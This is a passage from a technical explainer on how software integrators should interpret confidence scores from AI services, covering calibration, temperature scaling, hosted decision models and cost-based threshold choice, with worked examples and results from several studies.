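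For some mismatches, SmartGear only issues a warning. If the service returns "Plastic" but the program needs a type of equipment, for example, no conversion can supply the missing information. A warning is useful only if someone or something acts on it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested this in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, using seven language models that answered questions by calling a catalogue service. The researchers made the service return wrong counts without an error. The models gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time with no protection and 70.1% of the time with a warning. When the surrounding software withheld the suspect count, the rate fell to 1.7%, mostly because the models then responded that they couldn't determine the answer.

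### Retraining the model for one application

SmartGear leaves the provider's model unchanged, while Liu and colleagues' ChameleonAPI retrains the model around the decisions that one application makes. Liu and colleagues studied 77 applications and found that none used more than 54 image labels to make its decisions. The applications also grouped labels, with an average of 4.7 labels leading to the same action.

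Some wrong labels are harmless. For example, a waste-sorting application puts anything labelled "Shirt" or "Jacket" in the "Donate" category. If the service labels a shirt "Jacket", the application still makes the right decision. If it labels the shirt "Paper", the application recommends recycling it. Liu and colleagues call the second mistake a critical error because it changes what the application does.

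Ordinary training tries to minimise the number of inputs x for which the service's output differs from the true labels:

API(x) ≠ truth(x)

ChameleonAPI instead tries to minimise the number for which the application's decision differs:

App(API(x)) ≠ App(truth(x))

One photo-album application checks for landmarks first, then buildings, then people, and stops at the first match. If the correct category for a photograph is "people", the decision will be wrong when every label in that category scores below the service's cut-off, or when any landmark or building label scores above it. ChameleonAPI penalises these outcomes during training. It doesn't penalise the model for confusing "Person" with "Lady", because both labels lead to the same decision.

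Across 57 applications, ChameleonAPI reduced the share of wrong decisions to 16%, from 31% with a general-purpose model. Retraining the model on each application's own labels with the ordinary penalty reduced it only to 22%. *ChameleonAPI* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the work, reports 43% fewer wrong decisions than with an idealised method that picks the best answer from three commercial services for each input. In one application, ChameleonAPI's model missed more labels than the model trained with the ordinary penalty (21% against 18%) but led to 44% fewer wrong decisions.

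In the timing test, retraining a model for an image application took 8 to 24 minutes on one graphics processor and cost less than a dollar. The provider would then have to store and run a separate model for each customer's application. Integrators can't retrain a closed service's model themselves, and Liu and colleagues had to use open models in place of the commercial ones. Each model is also trained for a particular threshold, so the researchers trained a new one for each threshold they tested.

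ChameleonAPI doesn't necessarily solve the problem in Flood-Depths. Liu and colleagues define the correct decision as the one the program would make if it received the true labels. If the true label in the data is "Vehicle", the correct decision under this definition is to skip the car. Retraining can reduce the model's errors, but someone still has to notice that the word is missing from the program's list.

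### Evidence from commercial systems

Most of this evidence comes from public code on GitHub. Wan and colleagues looked through about 1,200 projects to find 360 non-trivial ones, and couldn't tell how many people used them. Of the 55 applications in the SmartGear study, only 23 had received a star or other sign of interest from GitHub users. A company with paying customers may test its software more thoroughly, have people review the results or monitor the service with tools that don't appear in the code.

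Commercial systems may also have problems that rarely appear in public code. Thirty-one percent of practitioners reported encountering mishandled request limits in most of their projects, the highest share for any misuse, but Ben Amor and colleagues found only 30 instances in the open-source projects. They suggest that many such problems occur in private production systems. The failure rates from open-source studies could therefore be too high or too low for commercial software.

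*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) used Microsoft's own records to analyse incidents at the company. Invalid output from a model accounted for 14.5% of the incidents in generative AI services, and the rest were slow or degraded performance and failed deployments. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. The study covers problems in the provider's own services, so it doesn't measure how often a customer's program mishandles a correct answer. Incident records also leave out any failure that nobody noticed.

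## What a confidence score measures

The pet classifier that labelled a scanned vaccination record "dog" gave that label a score of 0.73. The score compares "dog" with "cat" and "rabbit", the model's only other labels. Only a test on correctly labelled examples can show whether 73% of answers with such a score are right.

### Scores as shares of a total

Softmax turns the classifier's raw numbers, or logits, into shares of a total, so the scores add up to one whether or not any label fits. The table shows scores for the earlier vaccination record, first with three labels that don't fit and then with a fourth that does. All the figures are invented.

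| Label | Logit | e^logit | Score with three labels | Score with four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| cat | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| rabbit | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| document | 4.0 | 54.60 | – | 0.84 |

The scores depend only on the differences between logits. If all three original logits were lower by 10, the scores would be the same, so the division can remove any sign in the logits that every label fits badly.

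Adding "document" as a possible label cuts the score for "dog" from 0.73 to 0.11, although the picture and the logit for "dog" are unchanged. The ratio of the "dog" score to the "cat" score stays at about 4.5 to 1. Choice theorists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Even that ratio can change in services that let the integrator write the list of options. Jev, a hosted decision model from TypeSafe AI, takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, made 299,463 calls to Jev to find out how the list affects the probabilities. They focused on texts for which the correct option and its strongest rival each received a probability of at least 0.05.

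They found that one extra option typically changed the odds between those two by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after allowing for the variation between identical calls. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2. With 255 options, most of them from unrelated subjects, the factor was about 2.8. One extra option barely affected accuracy, so an integrator who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice the change in the scores.

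Rajput and colleagues also asked a separate yes/no question about each option. The scores then hardly depended on the list of options, but the highest-scoring option was correct 8.7 percentage points less often.

### Similarity, token probabilities and stated confidence

A face-comparison service typically converts each face into a long list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. It scores each pair of faces separately, with no list of competing labels, so several faces in a crowd can score high, or none.

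The chance that two pictures show the same person depends on both their similarity score and how many people the application searches, so a similarity of 99 doesn't mean a 99% chance. Suppose 1 in 10,000 pairs of strangers scores above the threshold. With the same model and threshold, a search through 1,000 strangers will produce 0.1 false matches on average, and a search through a million will produce 100.

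A language model's token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a particular string. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes two ways to score a list of options with a language model. In the first, software computes the log-probability of each option's name, divides it by the number of tokens so that long names aren't at a disadvantage, and converts the results into shares. In the second, an added component called a decision head reads one number per option from the model's internal state and converts those numbers into shares. Both methods score each option relative to the others on the list.

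An integrator can also prompt the model for a confidence score. This works with services that return no log-probabilities, but the model generates "90%" in the same way as any other text, and no formula connects that figure to the probability of its answer.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models for their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions. One task was to guess a person's age at death, given their sex and current age. When a guess had to be within a year to count as correct, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. On science trivia and reading comprehension, nearly all the models were underconfident. Subtracting a fixed amount from every stated confidence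 would therefore improve calibration on some questions and worsen it on others.

Those models, which include GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2025 or earlier. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, some of them newer, on 200 four-option questions. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% has an expected score of 0.1875.

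Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models in the test. An integrator can't assume that a recent model's stated confidence is better than an older one's.

Stated confidence can also depend on who appears to have written the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense report that six open models gave up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers presented as a user's. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for its confidence reduced the overconfidence, and an integrator can do this without retraining the model.

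### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as follows, for every score p between 0 and 1:

P(answer is correct | score = p) = p

Of 100 answers scored 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. Few answers have exactly the same score, so researchers usually group them into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct answers. Suppose the adoption site checks 20 answers:

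| Scores in the bin | Answers | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = (10/20) × 0.15 + (5/20) × 0.12 + (5/20) × 0.05 ≈ 0.12

In this example, the scores differ from the accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. They are too high in the upper two bins and too low in the bottom one, but the ECE doesn't show the direction. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and 20 answers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

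A low ECE doesn't guarantee a useful score. If a model gives every answer 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. To separate them, an integrator needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. Ranking is often measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

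An integrator with labelled examples can choose a threshold from uncalibrated scores, as long as correct predictions tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Calibration matters most to someone who has no such examples and wants to read the error rate directly from the score.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that newer image networks were more accurate than older ones but worse calibrated. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR100, the hundred-class picture collection. In their explanation, the training objective penalises a network for giving the correct label a low score. Once a large network gets nearly all its training pictures right, it can reduce the penalty further only by pushing those scores closer to 1, so its scores keep rising even when its accuracy on new pictures doesn't keep pace.

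The simplest remedy they tested was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before applying softmax. For K labels with logits z₁ to z_K:

score of label k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T))

A temperature above 1 brings the scores closer together, and one below 1 spreads them apart. Developers choose T using labelled examples that were not in the training data. With T = 2, the logits in the three-label example become 1.0, 0.25 and 0.05, and the scores change from 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11 to 0.54, 0.25 and 0.21. Dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the labels in the same order, so the model's accuracy doesn't change. In the 110-layer network, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

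Changing the temperature doesn't reorder the labels for one input, but with three or more labels it can change which of two inputs has the higher top score. Suppose one picture has logits of 2.0, 1.9 and −10, and another has 1, 0 and 0. Their top scores are 0.52 and 0.58 at T = 1, but 0.48 and 0.38 at T = 5. An integrator who changes the temperature therefore has to choose the threshold again, and can't always convert the old one.

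Integrators can apply a temperature even if the service hides its logits, as long as it returns a score for every option. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) proves that raising each score to the power 1/T and dividing by the new total gives the same result as dividing the logits by T. For T = 2, this means taking square roots before dividing by the total. Rounding limits this method. Jev returns only two decimal places, and about a third of the probabilities in a pilot test by Rajput and colleagues were exactly zero, so no temperature can recover the differences between those options.

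### One set of requests for many models

Rafe and Das compared kinds of model that a program might use to make automatic decisions. They tested four open language models and eight decision models from six families. Of the decision models, only Jev was a hosted service. They obtained the language models' probabilities by asking for them in the reply or by computing the token probability of each option's name. For comparison, they scored conventional classifiers, most of them trained on labelled examples of each task.

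Every decision model and language model received the same text, question and options in the same order. Each option had a neutral name, such as "o1", and a sentence defining when it applied. The names were neutral because a word like "billing" can influence a model's choice independently of the definition.

There were three main groups of tasks:

- **Workflow decisions:** 2,000 decisions about matters such as invoices and security incidents, with two to five options each.
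- **Intents:** 600 requests to a virtual assistant, each with 150 possible intents, such as checking a balance.
- **Social science:** four tasks with about 500 texts each, such as judging the politeness of a request or predicting whether a discussion will turn into a personal attack.

The workflow labels came from another AI model, so accuracy on them means agreement with that model. Rafe and Das also used the benchmark to study guaranteed error rates, out-of-scope requests and escalation.

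The first figure in each cell below is the ECE of the model's original scores. The second is the ECE after temperature scaling, with the temperature chosen using separate labelled examples of the same kind of task.

| Model and type of score | Workflow | 150 intents | Social science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.033 / 0.032 | 0.032 / 0.032 | 0.251 / 0.038 |
| Kev-9B, an open decision model | 0.087 / 0.047 | 0.377 / 0.046 | 0.138 / 0.029 |
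| Gemma-4-31B, stated probabilities | 0.106 / 0.043 | 0.022 / 0.026 | 0.258 / 0.033 |
| Gemma-4-31B, token probabilities | 0.244 / 0.064 | 0.058 / 0.034 | 0.409 / 0.071 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, token probabilities | 0.061 / 0.029 | 0.044 / 0.035 | 0.312 / 0.035 |

The same version of Jev had an ECE nearly eight times as high on the social-science tasks, where its accuracy ranged from 50% to 66%, as on workflows and intents. An integrator who had tested it only on workflows and intents would not have seen this difference and would have reason to trust its probabilities.

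For Gemma, the type of score also mattered. Its stated probabilities and token probabilities led to the same choice in nearly every case, but the token probabilities were much more extreme. The top option had a token probability of at least 0.999 in 78% of workflow decisions, even though only 74% of Gemma's choices matched the reference labels.

Other comparisons of Jev fit this pattern. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found that Jev's probabilities were better calibrated than the token probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on all eight tasks compared, though Jev could still have a large calibration error. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) used questions with known probabilities and found that Jev tends to give an option a very high score whenever the option's true probability is at least 0.5. Jev's answers to yes/no questions were better calibrated than its choices from a list.

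Temperature scaling reduced the social-science errors in the table to between 0.029 and 0.071, but these low figures make the scores look more useful than they were. For every decision model, at least a fifth of the social-science answers with scores in the top tenth were wrong. Scaling lowered the scores to match the accuracy without improving the ranking of answers much, so a strict threshold would still accept many wrong answers.

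The temperature also has to be chosen on the task it will be used on. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) chose a temperature on three pilot tasks and applied it to others. Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.157 to 0.121.

### A temperature chosen for shorter lists

A correction can do harm outside the conditions it was designed for. Kev-9B's developers supply it with a fixed temperature of 2.30, chosen on data with few options. On the 150 intents, this temperature raised the model's ECE from 0.051 (at T = 1) to 0.377.

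The arithmetic explains why. Suppose the best option has a logit of 8 and every other option has a logit of 0. These figures are invented:

| Number of options | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 2.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

Each wrong option gets a small share of the total, and the higher temperature raises that share relative to the best option's. The effect is slight with one wrong option, but with 149, the wrong options together make up most of the total.

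Kev-9B still chose the correct intent 85% of the time, so its scores must have been mostly too low. A program with a threshold of 0.8 would have rejected many correct answers. The integrator might conclude that the model was poor at the task, when the temperature had caused the low scores.

### When option names override definitions

Rafe and Das also tested whether the probabilities follow the integrator's definitions. For questions with two options, they kept the definitions and their order but swapped the names, so that "yes" stood next to the definition of "no" and vice versa. A model that followed the definitions would choose the same definition as before.

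On the workflow questions, swapping the names "yes" and "no" flipped 50.5% of Jev's answers, while repeating an identical request flipped only 1.3%. Jev's AUC for telling cases that met the positive definition from those that didn't fell from 0.89 to 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from chance. On the task of predicting personal attacks, the swap flipped 97.2% of answers. With digits or random letters as names, at most 2.8% changed, so the words "yes" and "no" evidently caused the problem.

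In *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, Sun (2026) found a similar effect in Jev and two other models. Swapping the names reduced the mean AUC across four decision rules from 93.8% to 23.2%. Every reply was still in the correct format, so a program that checked only the format would have accepted it.

Few integrators would deliberately define "yes" as "no", but one might define an option named "safe" as "safe to send to a reviewer". The model could then respond to the everyday meaning of "safe". Neutral names nearly eliminated the effect in Jev and take no extra effort to use. They matter less for Kev-9B and three other open decision models, for which the swap flipped only 4.2% to 6.5% of workflow answers.

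### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes pictures that people couldn't recognise but that image networks labelled as familiar objects with 99.99% confidence. One looked like television static, and the network labelled it "lion". The researchers used search algorithms to create these pictures, so the experiment didn't show how often unfamiliar inputs get high scores by accident.

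*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a mathematical reason to expect high scores. Its theorem covers ReLU networks, a common type in which each unit replaces negative values with zero. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits change at constant rates as the input changes.

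If all the numbers in an input are multiplied by a growing factor α, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to α, and softmax turns this growing gap into a score approaching 1. With two labels and a gap of 0.1α, the top score is 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 50 and 0.99995 at α = 100. The score rises because a straight line is extended far beyond the training data, not because there is evidence that the input belongs to the winning class.

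Temperature scaling can't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves the gap, so an input twice as far away reaches the same score.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to ordinary pictures, because a pixel can't be brighter than white. So Hein and colleagues also measured scores on real and artificial pictures. For a network trained on CIFAR10, the ten-class collection, the average top score was 0.95 on CIFAR10 test pictures, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on random noise. A threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR10 test pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

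The effect depended on the network and the input. A network for handwritten digits gave noise an average confidence of only 0.46, and the equivalent threshold would have rejected nearly all of it.

Training can reduce a network's confidence on unfamiliar inputs. When Hein and colleagues trained the CIFAR10 network to give low scores to noise, including noise altered to raise its score, the share of house numbers scoring above the threshold fell from 78% to 12%. For pictures from CIFAR100, which resemble the training pictures more closely, the share stayed at about 71%. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that adding an extra class to the network can rule out arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In a closed service, only the provider can make either change.

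The evidence on current models is more mixed. The theorem doesn't cover language models, because their inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary and can't grow without limit in the same way. *ConfidenceBench* includes questions that a model can't answer without having seen a particular object or event, such as what colour a kiosk on a Madrid street corner was on a certain day. The better models usually stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, rather than the near-certainty that older models showed on meaningless inputs. They were right somewhat more than 25% of the time.

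Other unfamiliar tasks are harder. *CALIBER* (2026) trained language models to report better confidence on mathematics problems and then tested them on other subjects. Calibration generally improved on science and trivia questions, but noticeable errors remained. Jev usually gave out-of-scope requests lower scores than requests that matched its known intents, but many still passed a threshold chosen for ordinary requests.

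### Errors that come with the input

A model can also be confidently wrong because someone gave it false information. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a different kind of error. Jev was shown a log of people joining and leaving projects and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. It often failed when the person had joined and left many times, but its confidence tracked these errors well, with an AUC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.03, so a threshold could have caught many of them.

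The researchers then added to the log a one-line summary that left out the person's last change. Jev followed the outdated summary in 61% to 100% of the cases that offered the outdated answer as an option, even though the log contradicted it. The AUC fell to 0.53, little better than chance. When the log contained only two changes, the AUC was 0.26, so Jev was usually more confident when it was wrong than when it was right.

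Many applications create this risk themselves. A support tool might give a decision model a day-old summary of a customer's account, and the customer may have cancelled since then. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness in the open models they tested, so switching models may not solve the problem. Checking that the summary is current would solve it, and an ordinary program can often do this by comparing dates.

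The argument for acting on high scores therefore cannot simply assume its second premise, that the score tracks correctness on the integrator's data, although the premise is sometimes true. Jev's scores ranked its answers well on intents and poorly on social-science texts, and the outdated summary removed most of the scores' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones on a task where they had ranked answers well. Calibration, the stricter form of the premise, is more fragile, since a longer list of options or a temperature from another task can make the scores miscalibrated while accuracy stays high. An integrator can rely on the ranking or the calibration only after testing the service on labelled examples from the application, with the same options, names and type of score that the finished program will use.

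## Choosing a threshold

The third premise of the argument for acting on high scores is that the threshold suits the consequences of errors in the application and that the integrator chose it using representative data. The first condition is simpler, because if a score were the probability of being right, the integrator could calculate the threshold from how bad each kind of error would be.

### The threshold that follows from the costs

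Suppose a program can either act on an answer or send it to a person for review. A wrong action costs E, a review costs R, and a right action costs nothing. If the answer has a probability p of being right, acting costs (1 − p) × E on average. Acting is therefore no more expensive than a review when

(1 − p) × E ≤ R, or p ≥ 1 − R/E

With E = 20 and R = 1, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. Acting on an answer that has a 97% chance of being right costs 0.6 on average, which is less than the review cost of 1. At 90%, acting costs 2 on average, so the program should ask for a review. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so the integrator can count them in money, minutes or complaints. If a wrong action costs as much as 100 reviews, the threshold rises to 0.99.

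The rule comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated worn print and electrical noise as a problem in statistical decision theory. The designer assigns a weight to each consequence of the machine's decisions, which include refusing to read a character, and the best machine has the lowest expected loss. Researchers still call the result Chow's rule. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it for any number of labels. If an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, the system rejects the answer when its probability is at most 1 − c.

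The rule works as long as the score falls on the correct side of the threshold, even if the probability isn't exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8.

The derivation assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get a share h of their cases wrong, a review costs R + hE on average, and the threshold falls to 1 − R/E − h. With the costs above and reviewers who are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold would be 0.92.

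### When nobody reviews the answer

The pet-adoption site has no reviewer. Its program either puts a photograph on the dogs page or leaves it out. Let F be the cost of a false positive and N the cost of a false negative. Acting costs (1 − p) × F on average and not acting costs p × N, so the program should act when

p ≥ F / (F + N)

This is a case of the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) of predicting the class with the lowest expected cost. If missing a dog costs the site three times as much as misfiling a cat, the threshold is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, and the site should publish some photographs even though they probably don't show a dog.

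This formula is easy to get slightly wrong. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, includes an example about loan applicants in which a false positive costs 1 and a false negative (a missed bad risk) costs 5. A comment in the code gives the threshold as 1/5, but the formula gives 1/6. The mistake is to divide the false-positive cost by the false-negative cost instead of by the sum of the two. It matters little here, but if both errors cost the same, it would put the threshold at 1 instead of 0.5.

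A program that can act, decline to act or ask for a review needs two thresholds. If either kind of error is 20 times as bad as a review, a moderation program should block a message when the probability of abuse is above 0.95, let it through when the probability is below 0.05, and send everything in between to a moderator.

### When a score of 0.95 means 85%

All of this treats the score as a probability. Suppose instead that answers scored 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, and the integrator keeps the threshold at 0.95. For 1,000 such answers, the integrator expects 50 errors at a cost of 1,000, the same as the cost of reviewing all the answers. The program actually makes 150 errors, which cost 3,000.

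Scores that understate accuracy do less damage than scores that overstate it. If answers scored 0.80 are right 97% of the time, each needless review costs 1, when acting would have cost 0.6 on average. A needless review wastes at most R, while a wrong decision to act can waste up to E − R, which is 19 in this example. An integrator who is unsure about calibration should therefore favour a higher threshold.

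In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) compared Jev, the hosted decision model, with an open model called Laya on Portuguese requests to a virtual assistant. Each request had five possible intents. When a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9. With that threshold, Jev's average loss was equivalent to 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 it had with a threshold tuned on labelled examples. With Laya's original scores, the loss was 0.99, barely below the loss of 1 from reviewing every request. Temperature scaling lowered Laya's loss to 0.79.

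When a wrong action cost 100 reviews, Laya cost 3.04 per request before scaling and 1.28 after it. Both are worse than reviewing everything.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, seems to go too far in concluding that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the scores are only estimates. For a version of Laya trained on the task, whose scores were well calibrated, Chow's rule cost 0.59 per request at the 100-to-1 ratio. The tuned threshold, which depended on a handful of errors in the labelled sample, cost 0.90. Tuning on labelled examples is still the better default for an integrator who knows little about a service's scores, but it takes enough examples to contain some errors.

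### Threshy and the tomato farm

Threshy, the threshold-choosing tool that the dog example came from, is for developers with no training in statistics. Cummaudo and colleagues explain it with a fictional developer, Nina, who is building a tomato-picking robot for a farmer called Lucy. The robot has to recognise five types of tomato and pick only the ripe ones. It visits the vines twice a week in the harvest season, so missing a ripe tomato matters little, but Lucy can't sell an unripe one.

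The work takes eight steps:

1. Nina builds a benchmark dataset. Lucy photographs 1,000 tomatoes and labels each with its type and ripeness. Nina runs the pictures through the cloud service and saves the true labels, predicted labels and confidence scores in a spreadsheet file.
2. She uploads the file to Threshy.
3. She moves a slider that sets one threshold for all labels and watches the true positives, false positives and missed positives change. A developer with a simple application can stop here.
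4. She enters the costs of right and wrong predictions, which Lucy helps her to estimate, and chooses settings for the search.
5. Threshy searches for a threshold for each label.
6. Nina reviews the suggested thresholds and their costs, and adjusts them.
7. She downloads a configuration file with the result.
8. She connects the file to the robot's software.

The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals, which here are more true positives, fewer false positives and fewer missed positives. It starts from many candidate sets of thresholds, repeatedly combines and alters them, and keeps those that no other set beats on every goal. The thresholds are in a separate file, so Nina can change them later without editing the program's code, and monitoring software can read the same file.

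Step 4 is probably the most useful, because it requires the developer to ask someone who knows how bad each kind of mistake is. Nina couldn't have worked out from the scores that an unripe tomato is worse than a missed one.

A separate threshold for each label makes sense too. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when probabilities contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off, and proposes one threshold per class. But each threshold is then based on fewer examples. Brom and Weigang tried this with 1,000 labelled requests across 59 predicted intents, or about 17 for each. When they aimed for 99% accuracy among accepted answers and relied on the observed accuracy, the thresholds missed the target in 34% to 85% of their trials. Lucy's 1,000 tomatoes would provide more examples per threshold, since there are only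 five types.

None of the eight steps involves setting aside labelled examples to check the chosen thresholds, so Nina would see how they perform only on the tomatoes she used to choose them. Whatever thresholds she chose, the robot would probably also leave ripe green tomatoes on the vine, because it judges a tomato ripe if its average colour contains a lot of red, and one of Lucy's five types is green.

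Cummaudo and colleagues do not report testing Threshy with users, which they list as future work. The tool's design is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that it helps developers choose better thresholds.

### PreCall and damaging edits on Wikipedia

ORES is a service that estimates the probability that a Wikipedia edit is damaging. Volunteers build tools with it and choose their own thresholds. One volunteer wrote PatruBot, which automatically undid suspicious edits on Spanish Wikipedia. Its threshold was low, and editors soon complained that they didn't understand why it had reversed their work.

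Kinkeldey, Gülenman and colleagues (2019), in *PreCall*, describe an interface meant to prevent such mistakes. A slider sets the threshold, and a chart beside it shows three measures:

- **Precision** is the share of flagged edits that really are damaging.
- **Recall** is the share of damaging edits that the tool flags.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of good edits that the tool flags.

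The user can also move any of the three measures and see the others change. Below the chart, rows of coloured symbols show how many edits would be rightly and wrongly flagged.

In the example from Kinkeldey and colleagues, people will check every flagged edit. A threshold of 0.5 gives a recall of 0.569 and a precision of 0.347. Lowering it to 0.3 raises recall to 0.751 but reduces precision to 0.22, and the tool flags 12% of all edits. The user chooses 0.4, which flags 8%.

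These figures imply that about 34 of every 1,000 edits are damaging. At a threshold of 0.5, the tool flags about 56 edits and catches 19 or 20 of the damaging ones. At 0.3, it flags about 117 and catches about 26. The lower threshold therefore requires roughly ten more reviews for each extra damaging edit it catches, so it is worth using if missing a damaging edit is worse than doing ten more reviews. PreCall users have to weigh missed edits against extra reviews by eye because the tool has no place to enter that ratio, while Threshy users have to put a figure on the trade-off.

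PatruBot needed a much higher threshold than a review tool, because nobody checked its decisions. If its model had performed like the one in the example, about two thirds of the edits it reversed at a threshold of 0.5 would have been good.

Kinkeldey and colleagues had only planned their user study when they described PreCall, so its benefit is as unproven as Threshy's.

### Coverage and selective risk

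Precision and recall suit a program that looks for one thing, such as damage. For a program that must choose among many labels and may decline to choose, two other measures are more convenient. Coverage is the share of inputs whose answers the program accepts. Selective risk is the share of errors among the accepted answers. At a threshold t:

coverage(t) = accepted answers / all inputs

selective risk(t) = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

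Each threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds produces the risk-coverage curve. Brom and Weigang's results for Jev on 1,000 Portuguese requests give four points on such a curve. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the number of extra reviews per error prevented.

| Accepted answers | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Extra reviews per error avoided |
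|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 53 | 5.3% | – |
| 900 | 90% | 21 | 2.3% | 3 |
| 819 | 82% | 6 | 0.7% | 5 |
| 728 | 73% | 4 | 0.5% | 46 |

The last column relates the curve to the costs. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, reducing the accepted answers from 900 to 819 is well worth the extra reviews, but reducing them further to 728 is not.

Because Jev rounds its scores, all 728 answers in the last row have a score of exactly 1.00. No threshold can separate the 4 errors from the other 724 answers, so the curve ends there.

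For some tasks, no threshold makes the answers accurate enough. When Brom and Weigang asked for the truthfulness of political claims on a six-level scale, only 45% of Jev's 20 most confident answers were right. When they asked the easier question of whether a claim was on the true side or the false side, 95% to 97% of the models' 100 most confident answers were right.

### Why a tuned threshold looks too good

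A developer can choose a threshold by trying many values on the benchmark dataset and keeping the lowest one with an acceptable error rate, but that error rate will usually be lower than the one in actual use.

Suppose the limit on risk is 5%, and the true risk at some threshold is 7%. If the program accepts 45 of the labelled examples at that threshold, there is a 38% chance that at most two of the answers are wrong, making the observed risk 4.4% or less. An integrator who tests 50 candidate thresholds instead of one has many more chances to be misled in this way, and the search selects the thresholds that happened to look good.

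Rafe and Das measured the effect on their workflow decisions. When they chose the threshold on the same decisions they scored, Kev-9B could accept 12% of them at a risk of 5%. When they chose the threshold on separate data, it accepted 2%.

Separate data gives an unbiased estimate of the risk, but the threshold may still be too low. The search stops at the first value that just meets the limit, so the true risk is close to the limit and may well exceed it. On intent requests, Jev's threshold from separate data accepted 93% of answers with an observed risk of 4.9%. The 95% upper bound on the true risk was 6.6%, so the result doesn't establish that the risk is below 5%.

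Brom and Weigang tested how often a threshold that meets an accuracy target on a sample misses it on the population. They treated 2,000 labelled requests as the population, drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 requests from it, and chose the lowest threshold that met the target on each sample. Where the target was demanding enough to affect the choice, the chosen threshold missed it on the population in 39% to 53% of cases.

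### Learn-then-Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) adds the missing safety margin by treating each candidate threshold as unsafe until the labelled data provide strong evidence that it is safe.

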